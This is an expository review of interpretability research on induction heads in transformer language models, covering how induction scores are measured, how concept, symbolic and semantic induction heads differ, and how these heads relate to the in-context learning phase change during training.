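These cases are a biased sample because the rule would already have found most occurrences with a long match. The study also chose the 16 heads by how well their attention to distant text predicts the next token, rather than by induction score. It did not remove any of the heads, so it shows where they attend but not what the model would lose without them.

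Heads chosen by the standard score can also use context. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) used two copies of a random sequence to find induction heads in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They then tested these heads on sequences in which a token has several possible successors.

Each sequence used eight random tokens arranged in four different orders. Each arrangement appeared eight times, and the 32 blocks were shuffled, giving 256 tokens in total. In a smaller version with the blocks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", the token "c" comes before "a" in the second block and before "b" in the third. To predict what follows "c", a head should attend to the tokens that followed "c" in earlier copies of the same block. A harder version, with 512 tokens, also arranged the blocks into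 larger repeating units.

The standard score did not separate two kinds of head, since both can score high on two copies of a random block, where each token has only one successor. Static heads, in earlier layers, kept attending to earlier successors regardless of which block they came from. Adaptive heads, in later layers, increasingly attended to successors from the correct blocks as the sequence went on.

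When Saanum and colleagues set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero, the two smaller models' accuracy fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped severely but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. These results are averages over 32 sequences. The models therefore need their induction heads for this task, but the experiment removed both kinds of induction head together, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from the adaptive ones.

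An adaptive head may get some of its information about context from a previous-token head. In a narrower experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers removed one previous-token head in layer 13 and observed the effect on an induction head in layer 14. The induction head still attended mostly to earlier successors, but it almost completely lost its preference for those in the right context. Other heads must therefore supply enough information to locate the successors, while the removed head helps to distinguish between them. The standard score could stay high after such a change, even though the induction head had become much less useful on text where words have several successors.

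Saanum and colleagues also tested 16 ordinary sentences, presenting the two examples in each sentence in both orders. In one, the narrator visits San Antonio and sees the Alamo, visits San Francisco and sees the Golden Gate Bridge, and then recalls seeing the Alamo and liking "San". An adaptive head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head in layer 2 attended to both about equally.

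Exact matching cannot explain this preference, since both names followed "San" and the words before the last "San" differ from those before the earlier ones. The head must link the Alamo to San Antonio, and the prompt supplies that link. Other sentences also require knowledge from training, such as that Stephen King writes fiction and Stephen Hawking does not. The sentences show that adaptive heads use context on natural text, but not always that the heads learned the relevant fact from the prompt.

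*Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025), a shorter study of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times. In layer 15, one induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. A test with only two copies would not reveal these preferences. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it, including the one that had attended to all copies about equally. Because this test used a single phrase, it shows that heads can differ in this way but not how common each preference is.

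### Matching by meaning

The translation head and the pattern-matching head that Olsson and colleagues describe can find a match even when no relevant token repeats. Both also score high on repeated random tokens.

The example for the translation head is a sentence about a temple in English, then in French and German. As the model processes a later version, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the next word. Its attention pattern is roughly diagonal, like an induction stripe, but departs from the diagonal where the languages differ in word order or split words into different numbers of tokens.

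The pattern-matching head works on a list of two-word items with numerical labels. A month and an animal get the label 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, and a colour and a fruit 3. A colon comes before every label, so a head that matched only the colon would spread its attention over all the earlier labels and put about a quarter of it on the right ones. This head puts about 65% on the right ones. For "January bird", it attends mainly to the label for "April fish" and ignores "grey bird", which shares the word "bird" but belongs to another category.

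Olsson and colleagues chose these heads as examples and call the evidence anecdotal, so it does not show what share of high-scoring heads behave this way. The pattern-matching head has a higher prefix-matching score than the literal copying head, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that a head copies more literally.

The 2022 paper suggests two explanations for why one head both copies and translates. The head may follow a general rule that includes copying as a special case, since copying English is like "translating" English into English. Alternatively, it may copy literally when it reads token identities directly and match more abstractly when it reads information from earlier layers. Removing the information from earlier layers could test the second explanation, which predicts that the head would stop translating but still copy.

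In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduce a tool that shows how a head behaves across a broad sample of text, and use it on Claude Haiku 3.5. They compute the induction score on ordinary text by averaging attention over the pairs of positions to which the literal rule applies. Early-layer induction heads often copied literally, while middle-layer heads matched more loosely. Some matched words across languages, some matched opposites, and others matched family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle" or items in the same place in two lists.

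One head matched rhymes. In a poem where one line ended in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Luger and colleagues divided the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Features are components of the model's internal representation that often have a recognisable meaning. The largest contribution came from a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head's output made another line break more likely.

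In this example the head copied exactly, but its matching features represented sounds. With a literal repeat, they would represent particular tokens. This supports the view that literal and abstract induction can be the same operation applied to different information, though the detailed account covers one head on one example. It also shows why using natural text does not by itself fix the score. "Gleam" had not appeared before, so a score based on repeated tokens does not measure what the head did there.

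HeadVis draws a broader conclusion, that a head's behaviour on the full range of text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". Three other heads illustrate the problem:

- **A head known for measuring line width** also connects the parts of long words and of years that the tokenizer splits in two. It attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.
- **A head known for answering multiple-choice questions** had no such questions among its strongest examples. It seems to help the model repeat content that earlier processing has marked as relevant.
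- **A head that responds to places** passed a test the researchers designed for it. In 98% of 185 sentences wrongly claiming that five cities were all in one country, the country's name attended more to the one foreign city than to any of the others. Yet many of the head's strongest examples on ordinary text did not clearly fit this pattern.

These cases are a good reason not to describe a head from one test. They do not show how often such descriptions fail, because Luger and colleagues studied only a few heads and did not choose them at random. Their three narrow tasks did not include the repeated-token test, and they call induction heads a clean case for their method. For the induction score, the best evidence in HeadVis is the rhyming head, where a broader view of the text revealed matching that a token-based score cannot detect.

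### Induction as a fallback

Variengien suggests why heads with different jobs might all score high. Random tokens have no grammar, topic or meaning, so repetition is almost the only way to predict the next token. Heads that do more complicated work on ordinary text may therefore fall back on induction. A high score would then show what a head does when its usual cues are missing.

Besides the translation head, *Some common confusion about induction heads* cites four heads in GPT-2 small that rank in the top 10% for both matching and copying. *Interpretability in the Wild* assigns them two different roles in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Two are induction heads, which help the model detect that "John" has appeared twice. The other two are name movers. Other heads use the information about the repeated name to shift the name movers' attention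 away from "John". At the final "to", the name movers attend to "Mary" and make that name more likely. The literal induction rule would instead predict "the", the word after the earlier "to".

The name movers therefore follow a different rule when the sentence provides one. However, the top 10% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is about 14 heads, and a head can rank among them without a high absolute score. The example shows that heads with similar ranks can function differently, but it is weaker evidence about heads that score close to 1.

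The fallback account is unlikely to describe every high-scoring head. The layer-18 head in Mistral puts about half of its non-sink attention on induction targets while processing novels, where many other cues are available, so induction appears to be its main activity. Variengien presents the broader claim as a suspicion. Testing it would require text where the literal rule and a more informative cue point to different tokens, as they do at the final "to". If a head follows the literal rule on such text, it is not using the rule merely as a fallback.

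### What the random-token test supports

Random tokens are a cleaner test than natural text of whether a head can match by repetition, because grammar and topic cannot explain where the head attends. If a head reliably attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of arbitrary tokens, it can match by repetition without help from familiar word pairs. This is true even if the same head also translates or matches rhymes.

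HeadVis scores heads on ordinary text by averaging attention over pairs of positions, which limits the score in the same way as a plain average over four copies. At a word with 20 earlier occurrences, the average cannot exceed 0.05. A head that handles common words perfectly could therefore get a low score, and the result would depend on how often words repeat in the sample.

A head's score on repeated random tokens doesn't measure how often the head uses induction on natural text. Suppose two heads both score 0.9, and an exact match is useful at one in ten positions in prose. At the other nine, one head attends to the start token, while the other tracks names or translates. Removing the first head would mainly test the effect of induction, but removing the second would also remove its other functions. If the model then performed worse, we couldn't tell from the score which loss was responsible.

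The test is also ideal for exact matching, since the matches soon grow long and each copy contains only one candidate. A head that finds the target easily there may do much worse on natural text such as "the Potters had a". A low score doesn't show that a head is irrelevant to induction either, since some heads do similar work on natural text without passing the test.

To measure how a head is used on ordinary text, a researcher can take positions with an earlier match and compare the head's attention to the token after that match with its usual attention at the same distance, as the Mistral count does. The researcher could then replace only that part of the attention pattern and measure the change in loss, which would show whether the model's predictions depend on it. Scherlis's test comes close, but it covers small two-layer models, where far fewer heads can do other work.

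## Induction-like heads that score low

A head can continue a pattern without following the token-by-token rule. It might copy a whole word, or detect that the third item in each group repeats the first. The random tokens in the repeated-token test do not form words, have no related meanings and play no roles, so a head that depends on words, meanings or roles can score close to zero and still do much of a model's copying on real text.

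### Words split into several tokens

Tokenizers often split a word into pieces that mean little on their own. For example, "windowpane" can become "window", "p" and "ane". A token induction head, the kind the standard test finds, copies this word in three steps, attending to each piece just before the model outputs it.

Copying token by token does not work for translation, because the tokens in the two languages do not correspond. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, "potatoes" is four tokens in French but two in English ("pot" and "atoes"), and no single French token is enough for the model to predict "pot".

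Feucht and colleagues therefore looked for heads that copy the meaning of a whole word, which they call concept induction heads. They expected these heads to attend to the word's last token, because that is the first position where the model has access to all the pieces, and earlier research had found that models tend to store the whole word's meaning there. In one example, "cardinals" is split into "card" and "inals". They combined the weights of several concept induction heads into one matrix and applied it to the model's representation at "inals". The result pointed to sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt.

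### A score for copying whole words

A head that raises the probability of "window" could be copying either the token or the whole word. Feucht and colleagues distinguish the two by looking one token further ahead, since a head that copies the whole word should also make "p" more likely.

Their concept copying score uses the same patching method as their token copying score. For "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", the prompt contains a block of random tokens, the word, a line break, and then the same random block followed only by "w". The researchers save one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" and restore it in an altered prompt that no longer contains "waxwing". They measure how much this raises the probability of "ax", and average the increase over 1,024 names and phrases.

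The highest-scoring head in Llama-2-7B, in layer 14, scores only 0.0011, a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point, and the next head scores about a tenth of that. One likely reason the effects are so small is that the restored output is one position too early to predict "ax" directly, so later heads have to carry the information forward. The score can rank heads, but it does not show that any one of them matters much to the model.

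A head might also raise the probability of "ax" by copying a list of tokens rather than a word. To check this, the researchers ran the same test with random tokens in place of words. In all four of their models, the largest effect was at most a third as large as with words. They call this preliminary evidence. Real words also make the test easier, because a vague hint of "bird" after "w" may be enough to suggest "ax".

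### Where concept induction heads attend

Just before "windowpane", token induction heads attend to "window" and concept induction heads attend to "ane". The standard formula counts only attention to "window", two positions before "ane", so a researcher who replaced the random tokens with real words would still miss the concept induction heads.

Feucht and colleagues measure this behaviour with a last-token matching score, the average attention from the end of the repeated random block to the last token of the word that followed the first block. In Llama-2-7B, it correlates with the concept copying score at 0.44, so it accounts for about 19% of the variation. Last-token scores also tend to be lower than next-token scores. A head may spread its attention over the word, since the model can sometimes guess "windowpane" by the time it reaches "p".

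Some of the leading concept induction heads have next-token scores of up to 0.20. They would fall below a cut-off of 0.3, although Feucht and colleagues adjust attention for the length of the value vectors, so their scores are not strictly comparable with others. The concept test repeats its random block exactly, so these heads may find where to attend by the same literal match that token induction heads use, but the standard test has no word for them to copy.

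The two copying scores are negatively correlated in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B. A few heads in each model seem to do both kinds of copying. Each model has 1,024 heads, so two unrelated rankings would share about four of their top 64 by chance. The overlap among the highest-ranked heads is larger in OLMo and Pythia than in the Llama models.

### Removing each group of heads

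The strongest evidence for two groups of heads comes from ablation. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words and a second list of their English translations, and asked for the last translation. Other versions asked for synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies, including copies of random tokens ("nonsense copying"). Each task had 1,024 prompts. The researchers ranked the heads by each copying score and replaced the top heads' outputs with their averages over 1,024 random documents.

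| Model | Training tokens | Effect of removing token induction heads | Effect of removing concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion | Nonsense copying fails, but translation, synonyms and antonyms survive | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer, but nonsense copying survives |
| Llama-3-8B | Over 15 trillion | Similar to Llama-2-7B | Similar to Llama-2-7B |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4 trillion | Similar to Llama-2-7B | Similar, but nonsense copying also suffers |
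| Pythia-6.9B | 0.3 trillion | Translation, synonyms and antonyms also suffer | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer much more than exact copying |

In Llama-2-7B, removing each group of heads damages a task that removing the other group does not, so general harm to the model cannot explain both results. The model can still copy English words after either group is removed, presumably because it can copy them by token or by meaning.

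Pythia does not show the same clean separation. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of copying may be partly fused because Pythia was trained on far less text. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot show whether the amount of training text is the cause.

The two groups might instead differ only in whether they handle long or short words, so the researchers repeated the experiment in Llama-2-7B with word length held fixed. Removing concept induction heads did less damage to the translation of single-token French words, but it still affected translation more than it affected exact copying. The contrast was clearer for words of two or three tokens.

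Removing token induction heads can also make a model paraphrase text instead of copying it. Llama-2-7B changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "have caught myself many times" after 32 of these heads, about 3% of all its heads, were removed. With the same number removed, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line, though the other models' rewrites were not equivalent. The researchers chose 32 because removing that many led to paraphrasing without stopping copying altogether, so the examples do not show how often paraphrasing happens.

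Another experiment suggests that concept induction heads carry meaning separately from language. The researchers took the outputs of 80 of these heads while Llama-2-7B translated the Spanish "niño" into Italian. When they inserted these outputs while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, it wrote the Chinese word for "child".

### Symbolic induction heads

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes heads that match items by their role in a pattern. Each prompt contains two complete groups of three tokens and a third group that the model must finish. If the groups are "lamp seven lamp", "green Oslo green" and "river glass", the pattern is ABA and the answer is "river". In an ABB prompt, the first group would be "lamp seven seven", and the answer would be "glass". The tokens are random, so familiar associations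 do not help. Llama-3-70B gets 95% of the answers right.

The literal induction rule predicts "glass" for both patterns. A separator follows each of the first two tokens in a group, so the prompt ends with a separator, and the token after the previous separator is "glass".

To find heads that carry the answer's role (whether it is the first or second item), the researchers paired prompts that have the same answer for different reasons. One prompt follows the pattern ABA and ends with "river glass", while the other follows ABB and ends with "glass river". The answer to both is "river". They then copied one head's output at the final position of the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. The model's answer should stay the same if the head carries the token "river", but should move towards "glass" if the head carries the instruction to repeat the second item.

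The score is the change in the logit of "glass" minus the change in the logit of "river". For example, if "river" is ahead by 3 before the swap and "glass" is ahead by 1 afterwards, the score is 4. The researchers averaged the score over 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly, and over both patterns.

The high-scoring heads, called symbolic induction heads, are in the middle layers and attend to the last item of each complete group. They depend on earlier heads that label each item with its role, and later heads turn the predicted role back into a token. When the researchers removed symbolic induction heads in order of their scores, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, as a control, had a similar effect only once almost all the heads were gone. This is a weak control because those heads were the least likely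 to matter for the task.

The symbolic scores correlate only weakly with the standard induction score, at 0.13 in the first version of the study and 0.11 in the revised one. The researchers conclude that separate sets of heads do the two jobs, but a low correlation does not prove this. Llama-3-70B has 5,120 heads, and most of them probably do neither job. Suppose 20 heads were symbolic, 100 were standard induction heads, and every head scored either 0 or 1 on each test. A correlation of 0.13 would then mean that about six of the 20 symbolic heads were also standard induction heads. Counting the heads that rank near the top on both scores would be more informative.

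Success on the task also does not show that a model has symbolic induction heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task with one complete example. The models developed heads that label roles, but applied the pattern without symbolic induction heads. Their layers gradually rotated the representations of the two candidate tokens until the correct one was where the model reads its answer.

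Some of Li and Webb's models solved the task without learning the pattern. When every token always played the same role in training, accuracy on similar prompts was near its maximum, but changing the model's internal representation of the role almost never changed its answer. It did so 98% of the time when tokens had no fixed roles. Testing for symbolic heads therefore requires intervening on them.

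### Semantic induction heads

In an earlier paper, *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for what they call semantic induction heads, which attend to one word and raise the probability of a related word. If a text mentions a pen used for writing, such a head might attend to "pen" and make "writing" more likely. To measure this, the researchers use a relation index. They select positions after both words where the head gives "pen" more than 2.2 times as much attention as any other position. From the head's output, they calculate what share of the total increase in probability, among tokens that have already appeared in the text, goes to "writing". The index is the average share over positions and word pairs. The 2022 copying score is calculated in much the same way, but it uses logits and credits the attended token.

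As printed, the formula applies the head's output weights to the current position rather than the attended position. That calculation would not measure the effect of reading "pen", so it may be a notation error.

Ren and colleagues applied the index to InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 384 heads, using texts with labelled relations. Some heads scored close to 0.3 for subject-verb and verb-object links, but the scores were below 0.1 when the related word was replaced with the tenth token of the text. They also tested seven relations between entities, such as "used for" and "part of", and found about 5 to 15 heads for each relation. For these tests, they replaced the entities with capital letters, so the heads had to rely on the sentence instead of known facts about the entities.

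A head could score above the baseline without encoding grammar by promoting words near the attended one. Subjects and verbs are often close together, whereas the tenth token can be anywhere in relation to them. An unrelated word at the same distance would make a better control.

Ren and colleagues did not remove these heads, so the index does not show that the model depends on them. They infer that the heads matter because some relation indices rise at about the same point in training as few-shot accuracy. They also compare the heads with copying scores but not with the standard prefix-matching score, so some semantic induction heads could score high on the repeated-token test.

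### One family or separate kinds

Whether all these heads count as induction heads depends on how loosely one defines induction. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads do more than copy literally, and the translation head they describe supports this. Under a broader definition, an induction head would find an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and continue as the text did there. Token, concept and symbolic induction heads all fit this definition, although they match on different kinds of resemblance and copy different things.

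Some heads behave like both token and concept induction heads. One head in layer 11 of Llama-2-7B ranks third for token copying but also attends to the last token of "windowpane". Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the leading concept induction heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, which suggests that token induction heads can develop into concept induction heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

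The argument for treating these heads as separate kinds is that they read and write different information. A token induction head finds a position where the preceding token matches the current one, and promotes the token at that position. Concept induction heads read the end of a word and pass on its meaning. In symbolic induction heads, the queries and keys mainly represent an item's place in its group, and the output represents the item's role. The ablations also show that a model can lose most of its ability to copy text exactly and still translate.

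This evidence supports a division between token and concept induction heads in the Llama models, although some heads perform both functions. The case for separating symbolic from token induction heads is weaker because it depends on a correlation. Concept and symbolic induction heads may overlap, since the scores of both correlate with those of function-vector heads, which carry information about the task a prompt demonstrates. Semantic induction heads fit the family least well because they link two words that have already appeared, and their definition does not require the current text to resemble anything earlier.

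### What a screen by induction score would miss

If a researcher removed the highest-scoring heads from Llama-2-7B and the model could still translate, that would show that translation does not need those heads. Translation might still depend on induction in the broader sense, because the concept induction heads could still be copying the meaning of each word.

Each kind of head needs a test that contains what the random sequence lacks:

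| Kind of head | Missing from random tokens | Complementary test |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction head | Words of several tokens | Restore the head's output and check whether the token after next becomes more likely |
| Symbolic induction head | Items with repeated roles | Swap the head's output between ABA and ABB prompts that have the same answer |
| Semantic induction head | Related words | Measure the relation index, then remove the head |

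The first two tests take much more computation than the standard score, because restoring outputs requires a separate run for each head on each prompt. With 1,024 heads and 1,024 words, the concept copying score needs about a million runs. A researcher could save time by shortlisting heads with last-token matching, but the correlation of 0.44 means this would miss some.

Even all these tests together would miss some heads that bring information forward from earlier text. The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues describe, for example, carry a user's opinion even when the user describes an answer without using any of its tokens. Chen and colleagues found these heads by looking for ones that affect the behaviour they were studying, and used the induction score only afterwards. This order avoids excluding a head because it fails a test unrelated to the task.

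## The score and the in-context learning curve during training

Much of the argument that induction heads supply most in-context learning relies on timing. Heads with high scores appear early in training, at the same time as the model gets better at predicting tokens later in the context. The strength of this evidence depends on what the measure of improvement includes and how precisely the two events can be dated from the saved checkpoints.

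### Loss by position in the text

Olsson and colleagues ran each model on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and averaged the loss at each position. The curve slopes downwards because later tokens are usually easier to predict. They define in-context learning as this decline. The definition covers anything the model gains from the preceding text, such as the topic or the characters' names, so it is broader than few-shot learning, which is the ability to perform a task after seeing a handful of examples.

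They summarise the curve in one number:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes the choice of tokens 50 and 500 as somewhat arbitrary. Token 500 is close to the end of the text, and by token 50 the model has usually seen enough to recognise the language and the type of document.

Suppose a model's average loss is 3.3 nats at token 50 and 2.9 nats at token 500. Its in-context learning score is 2.9 − 3.3 = −0.4 nats, and a more negative score means more in-context learning. The geometric mean probability of the correct token rises from 3.7% at token 50 to 5.5% at token 500.

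In the passage that reports its main result, the same paper reverses the subtraction to token 50 minus token 500, which would give the model in the example a score of +0.4. Readers need to check the sign before comparing graphs, because a falling curve means improvement under the first definition but deterioration under the second. "0.4 nats of in-context learning" corresponds to a score of −0.4 under the first definition.

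### The phase change

The study covers 34 models. Twelve are small models with one to six layers, and half of these have no MLPs. Six are full-scale models with 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest are small models trained only on internet books, models with an altered architecture, and controls for the altered models.

The researchers saved each small model every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, which gave 200 snapshots. They saved the full-scale models each time the number of training steps doubled, which gave 14 or 15 snapshots.

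In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there for the rest of training. Before this window, loss largely stopped falling around token 50 of the text, but afterwards it kept falling at later tokens.

The prefix-matching scores of some heads jumped in the same window. The overall training loss also fell more steeply than just before or after, leaving a visible bump in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues call this short period the phase change. One-layer models never formed induction heads, their loss curves showed no bump, and their in-context learning never improved much.

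The window is defined by how fast the in-context learning score was changing, so that score's improvement falls inside it by definition. The finding is that the matching scores change and the bump occurs in the same window.

They also say that over 75% of the final in-context learning forms in this window. A rise from 0.15 to 0.4 nats would be only about 63% of the final amount, so the 75% figure implies a starting level below 0.1 nats.

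The timing is uncertain because the main text gives 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while the technical description of the small models gives 1 to 3 billion. This matters because the training settings also changed during this period. The learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the researchers reduced the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, at about 5 billion.

Olsson and colleagues say that the phase change does not appear to correspond to any scheduled change. Under the second set of dates, however, the learning rate stopped rising inside the window. That alone cannot have caused the phase change, because the small one-layer models followed the same schedule without one, but it could have affected the timing.

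### Better and worse predictions

In the Harry Potter passage, most of the changes in prediction during the phase change were at tokens that occur several times. Predictions improved on "The Dursleys", for example, and Hoogland and colleagues saw a similar improvement within "Dursley" in their own two-layer model.

The model became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", where it now predicted "Dursley". This error is more informative than another success because an induction head should make it. A general improvement in the use of context would not obviously make the model worse at this token.

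The in-context learning score is therefore a net figure. Suppose induction lowers the loss by 3 nats at 20 out of 100 positions and raises it by 2 nats at another 10. The reductions total 60 nats and the increases total 20, so the average improvement is 0.4 nats per position. A model with half the reductions and no increases would improve by only 0.3 nats. The score alone doesn't show whether a model copies often and sometimes wrongly, or less often but more accurately.

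### One-layer models with smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, to test whether the change in in-context learning would shift with them. If the two shift together, that is stronger evidence of a connection than their timing alone.

The modified models, called smeared-key models, build the work of the previous-token head into the keys:

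new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1, during training. The first position keeps its original key. In "Clara Novak", a head with s = 0.1 gives "Novak" a key that is nine-tenths the key of "Clara". When "Clara" appears again, its query can match that key, and the head attends to "Novak" without relying on an earlier layer.

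If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with this modification should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The results matched the first prediction. In-context learning developed in the one-layer smeared-key model but not in the ordinary one-layer model, and it developed earlier in the two-layer smeared-key model than in the two-layer control. The paper's summary extends the second result to "two-layer and larger models", but the paper presents smeared-key models with only one and two layers.

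Besides permitting induction, smeared keys let a head look for a specific pair of adjacent tokens, such as "New" followed by "York", which an ordinary first-layer head cannot do. Some of the improvement could come from matching such pairs. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning. They add that larger models may use other mechanisms, and that the main mechanism may change later in training.

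### Why 0.4 nats can describe very different models

After the phase change, the amount of in-context learning is nearly the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. It also hardly changes as training continues. The similarity across model sizes is surprising because larger models predict better at every position and are best at predicting later tokens.

Large models gain most of their advantage over small models within the first ten tokens of the text. After that, loss falls by roughly the same amount in both. Small models catch up slightly in the middle of the text, which Olsson and colleagues attribute to their still making easy gains that large models made earlier.

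The invented losses below show how the score treats three models.

| Model | Loss at token 10 | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Large | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Large, faster to use the text | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | −0.1 |

The small and large models have the same score although their losses differ by 1.2 nats throughout. The third model predicts at least as well as the other two at every position shown, but its score is the weakest because it has made most of its gains by token 50. A model's score could also improve if the model became worse at token 50 and stayed the same at token 500.

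Under Olsson and colleagues' general definition, the gains in the first ten tokens count as in-context learning because loss falls as the text gets longer, but the score leaves them out. The researchers suggest that large models may need less information from the text because they already contain more information about the world, but also that they extract a lot from the first few tokens. The score does not measure how much each contributes.

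The difference in loss between the last token of the 8,192-token context and various earlier tokens also varied only slightly with model size, so changing the positions does not remove the puzzle.

The score can also stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes. As training continues, the loss at token 50 falls, so the loss at token 500 has to fall by the same amount for the difference to remain 0.4 nats. Early in training, simple statistics about which words go together can reduce the loss a great deal. Later reductions are probably harder to achieve and may come from new mechanisms.

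Olsson and colleagues call it a mystery that the greater ability and the greater difficulty balance so closely. They suggest that the information a model can get only from earlier text may overlap little with what it learns in other ways, so this part of the task would not become harder. Either way, they consider the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

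### Coarse snapshots and a shared cause

Matching scores and in-context learning may seem to change together in the full-scale models only because the snapshots are far apart. The small models have about 50 snapshots between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The full-scale models have one at 2.15 billion, and the next would come at 4.3 billion if the number of tokens per step stayed constant. The two largest models processed more tokens per step after the 2.15 billion snapshot, so their next one may have come later than that.

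The phase change in a full-scale model therefore appears as little more than a difference between two consecutive snapshots. Induction heads could have formed a billion tokens before in-context learning improved, and the graphs would still show both changes happening together. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a coincidence is less surprising with only 15 points in time.

The researchers also argue that two abrupt changes are very unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models. However, the models are not independent. They trained each model once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same texts in the same order. The small models trained on books went through the phase change in the same way, which is a useful check, but this check does not cover large models.

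Even if the induction score and in-context learning improve at exactly the same time, both changes could have a shared cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the phase change may be when a model learns to combine heads in different layers. This ability would make induction heads possible, but it could also produce other mechanisms that improve in-context learning. Large models have more heads, so they have more room for such mechanisms, which together might contribute more to in-context learning than induction does.

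The one-layer smeared-key model counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Its in-context learning improved even though it has no second attention layer, so the improvement does not require combining layers when the keys already contain the previous token. This does not show what happens in a 40-layer model, where induction heads and other combinations of heads could form together. Head ablations test the causal claim more directly, but Olsson and colleagues ran them only on small models.

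### The order of events in a two-layer model

More detailed measurements during training can show whether the parts of the circuit appear in the expected order. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the same in-context learning score in their two-layer attention-only model, subtracting the loss at token 50 from the loss at token 500 and averaging over 100,000 texts. Their prefix-matching score is defined differently in print, but it appears to measure the same attention as the standard score.

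They set the boundaries between training stages at plateaus in the estimated local learning coefficient, which is lower when there are more ways to change a model's weights slightly without raising its loss. They didn't use either score to choose these boundaries.

| Stage | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token usually follows each token |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
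| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads gain high matching scores, and the in-context learning score falls |
| 5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Previous-token heads start to develop before the induction heads that depend on them, as expected from the induction circuit. The fall in the in-context learning score here means that in-context learning improved.

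The heads that later became previous-token and induction heads also began to read from and write to shared parts of the residual stream during stage 2, well before in-context learning improved. If the ability to combine layers were enough, in-context learning might have improved sooner. However, the connection between these heads was still developing in stages 3 and 4, so the order of events does not rule out a shared cause.

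Stage 4 is as long as the first three stages combined, so the stage boundaries alone give only a rough time for the coincidence. The first four stages recurred in five training runs with different starting weights and data order. This check used the loss and the local learning coefficient, so it is good evidence that the stages are repeatable but weaker evidence that the head scores changed at the same point every time.

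Hoogland and colleagues also found a noticeable bump in the loss of a one-layer model, after an earlier drop in its local learning coefficient. Ordinary one-layer models cannot form the two-head circuit, so a bump in the loss is useful evidence of induction heads only when the matching scores rise with it.

### Predicting when induction heads emerge

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that the number of training tokens at which induction heads appear depends on how much text the model processes per weight update. This amount is the batch size (the number of sequences) multiplied by the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence).

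Most of their experiments used a two-layer GPT-2 model with 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of English web text. They tried batch sizes from 4 to 512 with a context of 1,024 tokens, and context sizes from 4 to 2,048 tokens with a batch size of 16. They also trained larger models with up to 350 million parameters and examined existing Pythia models with up to 7 billion.

The curve shows the highest matching score of any head at each of 30 training snapshots, measured on two copies of a random block, normally 50 tokens long. The moment of emergence is the first bend in the straight segments fitted to this curve, so it marks the start of the rise and does not depend on a cut-off such as 0.3.

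With B for batch size and C for context size, their equations are:

updates before emergence = T ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

training tokens before emergence = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The constant T is e^13.26, or about 574,000. The second equation is the first multiplied by B × C, the number of tokens per update. With larger batches or longer contexts, emergence therefore takes fewer updates but more tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the predicted number of updates by about 23% and raises the predicted number of tokens by about 55%.

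| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Predicted training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,820 | 60 million |
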